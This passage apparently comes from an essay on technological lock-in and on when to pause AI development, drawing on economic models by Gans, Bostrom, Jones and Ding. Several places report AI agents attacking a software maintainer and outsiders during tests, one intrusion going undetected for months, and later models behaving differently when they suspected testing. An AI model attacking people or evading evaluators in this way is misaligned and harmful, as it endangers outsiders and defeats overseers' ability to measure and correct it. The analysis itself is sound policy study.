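Their main example is the video recorder. Product tests found no consistent difference in picture quality between Sony's Betamax and its rival VHS, though people often say that Betamax was better and lost through bad luck. Sony introduced Betamax in April 1975, about two years before VHS went on sale in the United States in the summer of 1977. Betamax tapes lasted an hour, and Sony chose a small cassette because it thought people would want to carry tapes around. VHS had a bigger cassette and could record for four hours, enough for a football game. It was outselling Betamax within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to it.

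Liebowitz and Margolis also have an answer to Arthur's second example. If somebody owns B, they can sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later. With payoffs that rise in steps of ten buyers, the first hundred buyers would get a total of 1,450 from A and 1,750 from B, so B's owner can afford to outbid A's owner for the early customers. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which counts an eleventh group of ten, but the argument survives the correction.)

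Puffert replies that the owner of B has to know that B will turn out better, and nobody knows that about a new technology. A market can settle on A before anyone has the facts in the table. He and his opponents also disagree about Britain's small railway coal wagons. Puffert considers them a strong example of an inefficient technology that lasted, while Liebowitz and Margolis, in an encyclopedia entry for the legal website FindLaw, rely on a study which found that small wagons suited British conditions. The sceptics have the better evidence on the most famous case, the QWERTY keyboard. The studies they cite give the rival Dvorak layout an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most.

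This dispute matters less for premise 4 than it might seem. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that people often learn of a mistake when it is already too expensive to correct, but they don't call this inefficient, because nobody could have known better at the time. An opponent of toleration needs only the first point, since a lesson that comes too late to act on is worthless whether or not economists call the result a market failure. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse in the case of AI, because people who tolerate a path to find out whether it is harmful already know that they may want to leave it.

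The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis rely on would not work well here either. VHS won because its buyers wanted longer recordings and would pay for them. Much of the benefit of a safer AI system goes to people who never buy it, such as the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked during the British test in July. He could not have rewarded a company for selling a safer one, so the owner of a safer path may be unable to outbid the owner of a risky one even if society would gain from switching.

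Learning by use can contribute to lock-in. As Liebowitz and Margolis recount, Cowan published a model in 1991 in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. People may settle on the worse of two technologies because they never tried the other enough to learn how good it was. A central planner could avoid this by paying for more trials of the neglected technology. Tolerating agents without funding trials of the alternatives would produce much information about agents and little about anything else, and a cautious buyer might then prefer agents because their faults are familiar.

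### Why researchers crowd onto the leading path

A path can fall behind in research well before customers depend on its rival. Gans's model of two research paths, which assumes that their harms are independent, shows how this can happen. In each of two rounds, scientists choose to work on path A or path B. If research on a path succeeds, the path's quality rises by 1. Sectors of the economy range from those that get the full value of A and nothing from B to those that get the full value of B and nothing from A, and a sector in the middle gets half the value of each. If every sector uses A at a quality of 1 and A does no harm, the average value across sectors is therefore 0.5.

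Nobody has a reason to prefer either path at the start, so the scientists split evenly. Suppose that A succeeds in the first round and B does not. Everybody can use the first version of A for free in the second round, so scientists can earn money only from a further improvement. Those who improve A will share 0.5 if B does not improve and about 0.42 if it does. Those who improve B will share only 0.25 if A does not improve and about 0.17 if it does. The rewards for B are smaller because an improved A is worth buying in most sectors, while an improved B only catches up and will be bought only in the sectors that suit it better. More scientists therefore choose A, although they are free to work on B.

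Gans gives another reason for crowding, which applies even if neither path is harmful. Scientists compare their average share of the likely rewards on each path, but society should care about how much one more scientist changes the chance of success. An extra scientist usually adds less than the average on a crowded path and may add much more on a neglected one. If each extra scientist's contribution falls further below the average as more join a path, too many scientists end up on the leading path.

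Unless a regulator intervenes, neither the scientists nor the firms that use their work take account of harm to others. The crowding continues even after everyone knows that A is harmful.

### When it pays to improve a harmful technology

Suppose the first round of use reveals that A does harm of 1.5, measured on the same scale as its quality. At its present quality of 1, A does more harm than good, and people should stop using it. Even so, Gans finds that a planner who cared about everyone should not always move most of the scientists to B.

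If A alone advances in the second round, its quality will be 2, which exceeds the harm of 1.5 by 0.5. The average gain across all the sectors is 0.25. If B alone advances, its quality will be 1, but B is untried and may do the same harm. With a risk of 0.4, its expected net value is 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4, or 0.2 on average across the sectors, so it is better for A to advance. With a risk of 0.2, the average is 0.35, so it is better for B to advance. B is the better choice whenever the risk is below one third.

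The best division of scientists also depends on how the number on a path affects its chance of success. The table assumes that this chance is the square root of the path's share of scientists, so a path with a quarter of them has a 50% chance.

| Risk that B is harmful | Gain if only A advances | Gain if only B advances | Best share of scientists on A | Share on A in an unregulated market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
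| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 13% | 88% |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% | 88% |

On this assumption, 88 per cent would be the right share if neither path did any harm, so the market's mistake in the table comes entirely from ignoring the harm. The mistake is small when B is risky and very large when B is fairly safe. The planner never abandons either path. Even at a risk of 0.4, a fifth of the scientists stay on B, partly because it might succeed when A fails and partly because some sectors get much more from it.

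This is a real argument for working on a path that people already know to be harmful, but it is different from the argument from learning. The planner hopes that A will become useful enough to be worth its harm, not that lessons from A will help B. The argument therefore gives little support to anyone who defends agents as a step towards something safer.

The argument also concerns research more than use. In Gans's calculation, the planner stops using A if the second round of research on it fails. Unregulated firms would keep using it, and if every sector did so, society would lose 0.25 on average. A government that accepted the argument in full would pay people to improve A and ban its use until they succeeded.

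The result no longer holds if the harm exceeds two steps of benefit, because A's quality cannot go above 2 in this model. With a harm of 2.5, even a successful A is not worth using, and Gans accepts that the case for prohibition is then stronger. More rounds of research would raise A's maximum quality, but they would also give B time to catch up.

In his main version, Gans also holds the harm constant as quality rises. If the harm is instead one and a half times the quality, as Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about damage would suggest, A at a quality of 2 does harm of 3, and improving it has only made matters worse. Some of the harm from agents seems to grow with their abilities, as the AISI tests suggested, but researchers can also work on reducing the harm directly. If they cut it from 1.5 to 0.8, A would be worth using without further improvement in quality.

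The model also assumes that there are no switching costs, so firms and scientists can move freely between paths in each round. This assumption matters most for premise 4. At a risk of 0.2, B's advantage over A is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.1, so an average switching cost above 0.1 would make the planner prefer A. A society could then be right to keep improving a harmful technology even though a fairly safe alternative was available.

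Defending toleration of A because of lock-in relies on a problem that toleration helped cause. How hard it is to switch to B depends on how many people already use A and how far B has fallen behind, and society could have limited both by acting earlier. Lock-in is a good reason to improve agents once the world depends on them, but before then it is a reason to prevent that dependence.

### What holds AI on its present path

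Gans writes in his paper on AI adoption that market pressure and scientists' wish to beat established benchmarks can concentrate work on a few architectures. By the time the harm emerges, the current architecture may have progressed so far that switching is difficult or impossible.

Companies do not usually publish how they divide their researchers between agents and other designs, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how far research has concentrated on agents is indirect. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all build agents. The strongest evidence may be that market demand had led even Bengio, the best-known advocate of another path, partly back to agents, and by April 2026 he planned to build one. Demand probably has a stronger effect on researchers who have no particular objection to agents.

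How easily a company could change paths depends on how much of what it already has would still be useful. Its chips, network designs, raw text and much of its staff's skill would carry over to Scientist AI. But it would have to pay to train new models, because LawZero's guarantees require training from scratch.

A design that avoids neural networks, such as one based on formal proof, would be much harder to switch to than Scientist AI, because most of the specialised chips and much of the expertise would lose their value. Scientist AI is easier to reach because it resembles current AI systems, but that resemblance also makes it doubtful whether it is the safer path.

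Customers may find it harder than engineers to switch away from agents. A company that has handed its bookkeeping to agents cannot get the same service from a system that only answers questions. It would have to hire bookkeepers again, possibly after its former ones had left and others had stopped training for the work. Investors have similar reasons to resist if they have paid for data centres expecting agents to replace a great deal of paid work. Technical similarity between the systems does not reduce these obstacles, which suggests that lock-in to agents will depend more on how far other businesses have reorganised around them than on the technology.

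A ban would not remove that demand. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) argues that the direction of technology depends on market incentives as well as regulation, and that overly strong rules reduce experimentation. Companies barred from selling agents might invest in the closest product still allowed, which would not necessarily be safer.

### Entrenched power and values

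Technological lock-in can occur even when almost nobody would mind the change itself. In 1967 the Swedish government moved all traffic from the left side of the road to the right overnight. No driver could have made the change alone, but few stood to lose much once everyone had switched. Entrenched power is different because somebody wants things to stay as they are and can stop others from changing them.

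Liebowitz and Margolis draw this line too. In the FindLaw entry they limit their optimism to markets, and mention governments, religions and slavery as cases where it may not hold. People who would gain from a better government can't normally pay a despot to step down, since nobody could enforce the contract. Such bad arrangements might last a very long time. Liebowitz and Margolis could accept the light-water reactor story without giving up their view of markets, because the military made the decisive choice.

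AI might entrench power if a government used it to watch its opponents, or to do the work of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation every ruler has so far needed. Values could also become fixed without a ruler if most people took advice from a few systems and developers trained each new system on the output of the last. The same moral assumptions might then pass from one generation to the next with little correction, and later generations might see nothing wrong with them.

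This kind of lock-in is a harder problem for the argument from learning than the technological kind. When changing paths is only difficult, information still helps people decide whether to change, and research can make changing easier. Under an entrenched government, the people who learn that something has gone wrong can't correct it. The government can also deliberately make change harder, so it makes little sense to assign a fixed withdrawal cost, as the earlier example did when it allowed a cost of up to 1.6.

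Moving to the safer path would not necessarily help. LawZero's proofs do not cover misuse, and a dictator could find an honest and accurate predictor very useful. Whoever controls it might also be able to alter the instructions it uses to judge harm. Agents are especially useful to someone seeking power because they can carry out orders without human helpers who might refuse. Still, who controls an AI system could matter as much as how it works. A country might lock itself into agents without anyone gaining lasting power, or it might avoid agents and still end up with one company or ministry controlling the advice everyone receives.

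### Paying for both paths

The obvious remedy for technological lock-in is to fund the safer path while the risky one is in use. Gans recommends this for AI. He proposes that governments support basic science and spend some of the money on architectures that nobody is currently developing, even if one dominates in practice.

The earlier numbers give an idea of what this is worth. Let *b* be 1, *d* be 4 and β be 0.9, and suppose that path A is in use with a 0.3 probability of being harmful. Path B has a probability of only 0.1, so a year of B is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, but B is not ready. If a year of research will make it ready, and a year of use will settle whether A is harmful, society will have somewhere to go in the second year if it needs to. That is worth:

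0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16

Over ten years of using B, the same research is worth about 1.1 years of A's benefits, even though there is a 70 per cent chance that nobody will need it. If B would have been ready three years later without the funding, the research is worth only about 0.44 years, because it only makes B available sooner. It may also be worth nothing if A and B share a hazard.

How quickly money can redirect research depends partly on the two technologies. *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* (Donald, 2023) finds that when policies favour clean energy over dirty energy, the size and speed of the shift depend on how readily users can substitute one for the other and how much knowledge flows between them. Scientist AI can borrow a good deal from mainstream AI, but whether it could replace agents depends on the job, since it could do so quite easily for a chemist who wants hypotheses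 but hardly at all for a company that wants its invoices paid.

Research grants also may not be enough, because in Arthur's account a technology improves through use, and a well-funded design with no users could keep falling behind. It needs customers who have their own reasons to prefer it. Canada was such a customer for heavy-water reactors and kept them going. Television broadcasters stayed with Sony's Beta format for years after home viewers had given it up, because it was better for editing. Governments could support Scientist AI by buying it for scientific research, or for official decisions where a reliable estimate of uncertainty matters more than speed.

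LawZero's plan to sell the Predictor as a guardrail for agents would bring it users sooner than any of this, but would also make the safer path's income depend on the risky path's success. Engineers would spend their time on what agent companies wanted from a guardrail, such as quick answers about single actions, and might put off the harder work of building a system that could replace the agents.

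## What delay costs and what it buys

Even with public money, developers would need years to make a safer path ready, and in the meantime people would go without some of the risky path's benefits. Defenders of toleration count this delay as a harm. Premise 5 requires the lessons and the earlier benefits to outweigh the risky path's expected harm, so anyone who tests it has to estimate how much people would lose by waiting.

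*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), is the most detailed attempt to weigh the harms and benefits of delay. Bostrom asks when developers should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for later work the calculation on an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future.

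### Forty years against 1,400

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to give everybody the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a chance *c* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as:

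(1 − *c*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *c* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would extend average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If it extended it only to 60, the cutoff would be 33 per cent. The figure also assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3 per cent, the cutoff under Bostrom's formulas is 44 per cent, and at the discount factor of 0.9 used in the earlier examples it is about 19 per cent. If life also became twice as good after the launch, the cutoff at the 3 per cent rate would rise to 72 per cent.

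Commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that the calculation gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and for the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Most people would find the second option monstrous, however long the survivors lived. Bostrom replied that he had shown only that life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable.

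### When waiting stops paying

Developers can also launch later, after more safety work. Let *m* be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, which is 1/40 or 0.025, and let safety work reduce the risk of catastrophe at a yearly rate *r*. During a year's delay, a fraction *m* of people die who would otherwise have had a 1 − *c* chance of a very long life. In return, the risk to everybody else falls by *rc*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *rc* is more than *m*(1 − *c*), which means as long as:

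*c* > *m* / (*m* + *r*)

Further waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk has fallen to 20 per cent if *r* is 0.10, or 33 per cent if *r* is 0.05. Bostrom's exact formula also allows for the few deaths that would still occur after a successful launch, which lowers both figures by about a percentage point. It gives the following waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
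|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These figures agree with Bostrom's own table, which has no row for 5 per cent. A reader who recoded the calculation found a misprint in his table. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, not 14.3. The longest waits tend to come at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless.

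Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after the launch and some aversion to risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best plan is still to wait only until the chance that everyone dies is about 18 to 22 per cent and then launch, unless it was lower to begin with.

The stopping point depends on how many years a person has left to live. At *r* = 0.10, someone with ten years left should stop waiting once the risk falls to 50 per cent, and someone with 60 years left once it falls to about 14 per cent.

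Repeating the calculation each year need not postpone the launch forever, though another reader worried that the people alive each year would always decide to wait again. The rule depends on the current risk, which falls every year, so the remaining wait gets shorter.

### The safety windfall

So far *r* has been constant, but Bostrom expects it to jump once the real system exists. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which findings will still apply. Afterwards they can probe the system itself, raise its abilities gradually while they look for failures, and use it to help with the research. He calls the result a "safety windfall". His argument is the strongest recent form of the argument from learning, because it gives a reason that going further along the risky path would help safety researchers learn faster.

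In his main scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, and 25 per cent a year for the next year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 per cent for five years and finally to 2 per cent. A risk of 20 per cent falls to about 10.5 per cent in the first 16 months. At 5 per cent a year, the same reduction would take more than twelve years.

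Suppose developers will launch in five years whatever happens. If they finish the system only at the end, ordinary safety work that cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year lowers it from 20 to 15.5 per cent. If they have the system from the start and study it for five years before launching it, the risk falls to 8.6 per cent. Bostrom therefore advises hurrying to capability and pausing before deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would normally take five years to build, and ordinary safety work progresses at the same rate, a decision-maker who starts with a risk of 20 or 50 per cent should get the system immediately if possible and then pause for 16 months. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, it is better not to hurry.

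Most of this gain comes from repairing the system. Bostrom separately estimates the value of testing whether it is safe. In his model, developers initially consider seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 per cent equally likely, and they run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk fails a test 30 per cent of the time. Across eight scenarios, the tests raise expected welfare by 0.06 to 3.6 per cent, sometimes by bringing the launch forward and sometimes by delaying it. Bostrom attributes these small gains to assumptions such as infrequent and rather insensitive tests. Even so, remedies seem to matter more than warnings here, as in the earlier example of irreversible use.

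Nobody has measured the rates that Bostrom uses, but AISI's closed experiments support the general idea. Researchers learned things from Mythos 5 that they could not have learned from a model that never attacked. The attack rate fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to at most 1 per cent for two later Anthropic models. If those tests measured danger accurately, risk would have fallen much faster than Bostrom assumes.

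Some of that improvement may not be real, because the later models more often suspected they were being tested. The earlier Opus 4.8 had also attacked far less often than Mythos 5, so much of the rapid progress removed a danger that had grown as capability increased, and that part should be subtracted from the windfall.

Bostrom also assumes that nothing goes badly wrong while developers study the system. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions by Claude all happened during tests, so studying a powerful system carries some risk. In the 20 per cent example, that risk would have to exceed about 11 per cent over 16 months to cancel the gain in safety. None of the tests in 2026 were nearly that dangerous, though tests of a superintelligence might be.

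### If nobody keeps the pause

The advice to hurry has two parts, and developers could follow only the first. The next table compares hurrying with taking the usual five years, using Bostrom's rates and undiscounted years of life.

| Plan | Risk at launch, from 20% | Life expectancy | Risk at launch, from 50% | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurry, then pause for 16 months | 10% | 1,215 years | 26% | 1,002 years |
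| Hurry, then launch at once | 20% | 1,120 years | 50% | 700 years |
| Take five years, then pause for 16 months | 8% | 1,105 years | 20% | 960 years |
| Take five years, then launch at once | 15% | 1,049 years | 39% | 762 years |

At a starting risk of 20 per cent, developers who hurry and break their promise to pause give people a slightly higher life expectancy than developers who go slowly and keep that promise. But the developers who hurry also more than double the chance that everyone dies. Anyone who finds it absurd to rank them higher has a reason to doubt that life expectancy is the right measure.

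At a starting risk of 50 per cent, the pause matters on Bostrom's measure too. If the pause is equally likely to hold on either schedule, hurrying is better on that measure only when that likelihood is above about 60 per cent. Hurrying carries a higher risk of catastrophe in every comparison, because it gives up five years of ordinary safety work.

The leading developer could pause alone for as long as its lead over competitors lasts. Bostrom likes this option because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, and a 16-month pause would probably require an agreement. A lead of just under four months would still be enough for nearly two-thirds of the reduction in risk, from 20 to 14 per cent, if the leader spent all of it on safety. That is harder if the leader hurries and competitors respond by hurrying too.

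A government-enforced pause could last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways it could backfire. Military projects might be exempt, or work might move to countries that refuse to join. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends. A pause could also become permanent, and he compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off.

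### People who do not exist yet

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's whole approach. Bostrom helped found longtermism, the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to the interests of the vast number of people who could live in the future, but here he leaves those people out. Although Bostrom says so openly, Haggstrom thinks the disclaimer lets him advance a reckless conclusion without having to defend it. Bostrom replied in the online discussion that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but wants to work out what it implies because it may be part of a more plausible position.

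The result is very different on an impersonal view. Deaths from old age do not end humanity, so *m* in the stopping rule becomes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 1 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months on the person-affecting view. Humanity then has about a 96 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80 per cent if it launches immediately. Few people would expect safety work to continue at that pace for three decades, and in Bostrom's own scenarios it slows to 2 per cent a year. But even at 2 per cent, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to about 5 per cent.

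*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the other risks combined, and tends to increase it if the other risks are higher.

Many people hold a view somewhere between the two. A reader calculated what would happen if everybody now alive gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait before launch would grow from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about another 1,000 years, and the chance of catastrophe at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent. The case for an early launch therefore requires people to care almost nothing about what happens after they die.

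How much people care about future generations is partly an empirical question. One participant in the online discussion cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Others replied that governments plan for nuclear waste and the climate well beyond the lifetimes of current voters. Both sides could be right, since people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care more than a tenth as much.

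Haggstrom also thinks Bostrom misjudges what people want for themselves. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom allows for risk aversion, using estimates from health economics. Without discounting, these lower the 97 per cent cutoff only to about 93 per cent. But they come from choices about ordinary lifespans, so they may be a poor guide to how people value a life of 1,400 years.

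Bostrom also does not count any outcome as worse than death. Several readers feared that a badly made superintelligence, or one that served a few powerful people, could leave everyone else in lasting misery. If that could happen, the acceptable risk would be lower than any of the figures above. Haggstrom's last complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent, which affects how fair the risk is more than how large it is.

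### Longer lives by other means

The harm from waiting also depends on what medicine can do in the meantime. If ordinary research, or AI well short of superintelligence, halved the yearly death rate, and safety work cut the risk by 10 per cent a year, waiting would be worthwhile until the risk fell to 10 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the justified wait would grow from eight months to six and a half years.

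Bostrom notes that if people became confident of a 90 per cent drop in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to put off the launch for 50 years. He also works through scenarios in which the death rate falls to its lowest level as soon as the system exists. In one of them, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. He estimates much else in detail but not how likely any such breakthrough is, though he says progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. A reader who expects a breakthrough within 20 years can accept all of his other assumptions and still reject an early launch.

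Bostrom also leaves out the option that matters most for premise 5, a different way of building AI. In his model, developers study a dangerous system and later launch that same system, so the windfall makes the risky path safer but does nothing to improve a safer one. Suppose a safer path would bring the same medicine five years later. On his measure, waiting for it would be better than launching the risky system at a 20 per cent risk, as long as the safer path's risk was below about 10 per cent. If a question-answering system could help scientists find some of the same cures sooner, the safer path could be somewhat riskier and still be worth waiting for. The figure of 170,000 deaths a day applies to having no superintelligence at all, and a policy that closes only the most dangerous path would be responsible for fewer of them.

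### What people learn by waiting

Developers may also learn how large the risk is by delaying. Suppose they know that it is either 5 or 35 per cent, with equal chances, and that a year of research will tell them which. Safety work again cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Without the research, they should treat the risk as 20 per cent and launch after eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of about 1,121 years. If they wait the full year, they can then launch at once if the answer is 5 per cent, or keep working for another five years if it is 35. This raises life expectancy to about 1,146 years. Some delay can therefore be justified by what developers learn from it, even for people who care only about their own lifespans.

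Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slow growth gives institutions time to adapt and researchers time to find remedies. In their extended model, a dangerous technology can become safe over time, but this is less likely the further people have scaled it up. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's windfall, in which remedies come fastest once the most powerful system exists. Both can be true if the powerful system stays in the laboratory, where researchers can study it closely while society has little to repair. If it goes straight into wide use, researchers may learn more about its faults while those faults become harder to correct.

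### Wealth and the risk of extinction

The economist Chad Jones used a 2024 model, which Bostrom also summarises, to study how long society should run an AI that raises incomes but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

In a simple example, how long society should continue with AI depends heavily on the value of extra income. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, and a person's welfare is 6 + ln *y*, where *y* is income as a multiple of today's. Another year of AI adds 0.1 to welfare but carries an expected loss of 1 per cent of welfare, so society should continue until welfare reaches 10, when the two are equal. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction by then is 33 per cent. Now suppose that welfare is 7 − 1/*y*, so that extra income matters much less to people who are already rich. Welfare today and the value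 of the first small rise in income are the same as before, but society should now stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. This agrees with Bostrom's result. Both hold because longer lives do not lose value as people get richer the way extra consumption does.

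Faster growth might even reduce the total risk. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Getting through this period sooner could improve humanity's long-run chances even if the danger were greater in the short run. Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell wrote a 2024 paper on the same subject. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite it, along with Jones's paper, as a case where it can be best to deploy a dangerous technology to a limited extent even though its risks are already known.

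If the yearly risk is 1 per cent and society needs 50 years to become rich enough to remove it, the total risk is 39 per cent. If growth doubles and the yearly risk stays the same, the period lasts 25 years and the total falls to 22 per cent. If faster growth also doubles the yearly risk, the total returns to 39 per cent. Faster growth therefore reduces the total only if it shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. If the risk comes from each new invention rather than from the years spent living with them, faster growth does not help, because society has to go through the same inventions at any speed.

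Neither Jones's argument nor this one relies on learning. Both weigh known risks against known benefits, so they could justify tolerating risky development even if nobody learned anything from it. Both are also about growth in general, so an advocate of AI agents who uses them still has to show that agents raise growth, or spending on safety, by more than a safer path would.

### The pause letter in hindsight

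Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers.

The second reason is better. Many of the faults that worry researchers in 2026 hardly existed in 2023. Researchers could not have learned from GPT-4 how an agent comes to justify an attack on a software maintainer. Bostrom's windfall also supports this reason, because a pause improves safety more when developers already have the system they are worried about.

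But a six-month pause would have delayed those lessons by at most six months, so it is wrong to count everything people have learned since 2023 as a loss from pausing. On Bostrom's figures, with a catastrophe risk of 20 per cent, delaying superintelligence by six months would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one percentage point. Laboratories could also have used the time to write the shared safety protocols that the letter asked for. A rule about isolating tests, which could have been devised without a more powerful model, might have kept the agents in AISI's and Anthropic's tests off the open internet.

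The absence of significant harm is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without a disaster lower the estimated chance that one is coming from 20 to only about 18 per cent. If the danger grows with capability, disaster-free years with weaker systems should lower the estimate even less.

The claim that no significant harm had occurred also depended on people noticing any harm that did occur. Anthropic had not yet discovered its model's January intrusion when Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June. The attack on Hugging Face and AISI's failed test came a few weeks after their paper. As far as anyone knows, the harm in all these cases was limited, so the claim still holds if "significant" means large or lasting. But it no longer supports much confidence about the next generation of models, because several of the stronger models misbehaved more often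 than their predecessors and some of the worst conduct went undetected for months.

The 2023 letter was probably too early, mainly because the systems worth studying did not exist yet. In 2026 researchers have agents that attack outsiders in closed tests, and they have methods for finding out why. Bostrom thinks a short pause is worth most at roughly this stage. His list of ways that pauses go wrong includes a pause so early that people decide it was pointless, and an ignored warning of a catastrophe that does not come. Either can make people less willing to listen later. The 2023 letter did not lead to a pause, so anyone who proposes one now has to explain why the second warning deserves more attention than the first.

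## Whether lessons are shared and acted on, and who bears the risk

A second warning will do more good than the 2023 letter only if developers act on it. Premise 6 requires that people share lessons and act on them, and that the risk be fair to those exposed to it. Most of the earlier examples assumed a single decision-maker, so they took for granted that lessons would be shared and acted on.

### Why a developer takes too much risk

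Let *b* again be 1, *d* be 4 and β be 0.9, and suppose a year of full use reveals whether a technology is harmful. Society should run that trial only if *p* is below about 0.39. A developer that gets all the benefit but bears half the damage will run it whenever *p* is below about 0.66.

At *p* = 0.6, the trial is worth 0.16 to the developer and −1.04 to society. The lesson is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to both, because both would continue only if the technology proved harmless. The totals differ only because the first year's expected damage is 2.4 for society but 1.2 for the developer. A developer can therefore honestly say that it is taking a risk in order to learn, even when the lesson does not justify the risk.

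Lessons can also help outsiders, which makes a trial easier to justify. If other developers could use the finding to avoid harm of their own, and this was worth more than 1.04, the trial would be worthwhile for society even at *p* = 0.6. But a developer that keeps the finding secret prevents this benefit, and nothing else could justify the trial in this case.

### Why a developer may keep its lessons secret

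Companies have reasons to hide bad news, such as lawsuits and lost customers. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies another, that a warning may lead competitors to speed up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and began helping defenders repair the affected systems. Rivals could also infer from the announcement how far Anthropic had got. OpenAI's chief executive called it "fear-based marketing". Ding accepts that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, so news of progress can prompt a competitor to act.

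In Ding's model, a laboratory that finds proof that its system can do something dangerous can help defenders protect themselves by publishing it. A rival would then learn that the hazard is real, which makes rushing less attractive, but also that the laboratory is probably well advanced, which makes catching up more urgent. In the numerical example, the rival speeds up only if it thinks the laboratory is at least 60 per cent likely to be advanced. Advanced laboratories make 70 per cent of the dangerous findings, so if every finding became public, the rival would always speed up. But advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose from a faster rival, so a published warning is weaker evidence of a lead.

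The next table shows what happens as outsiders pay laboratories more for reporting. Without any reports, the chance of an accident is 3.6 per cent.

| Reward for reporting | Findings reported by advanced laboratories | Findings reported by others | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.02 |
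| Safest level | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.04 |
| Higher | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Very high | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.08 |
| Higher, with a confidential channel as well | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.16 |

In the first row, laboratories keep nearly all their dangerous findings to themselves. Rewards lead them to share more, but past a certain point the race speeds up enough to do more harm than the extra warnings prevent. The confidential channel works best because an advanced laboratory can warn defenders without informing its rival.

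On the same numbers, the effect of sharing lessons depends on who receives them. A law that made laboratories publish every finding would raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points, since the rival would always speed up. Sharing the findings in confidence with the same defenders would lower the risk by 0.6 points if none leaked.

More reassuringly, Ding also proves that if a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, any warning it chooses to give lowers the risk. If the warning didn't, the laboratory would have stayed silent. The guarantee fails if warnings bring other rewards, such as publicity, so the complaint about marketing matters even if the warnings are true. The guarantee can also fail if a warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the faster race endangers other people.

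### When openness slows a race

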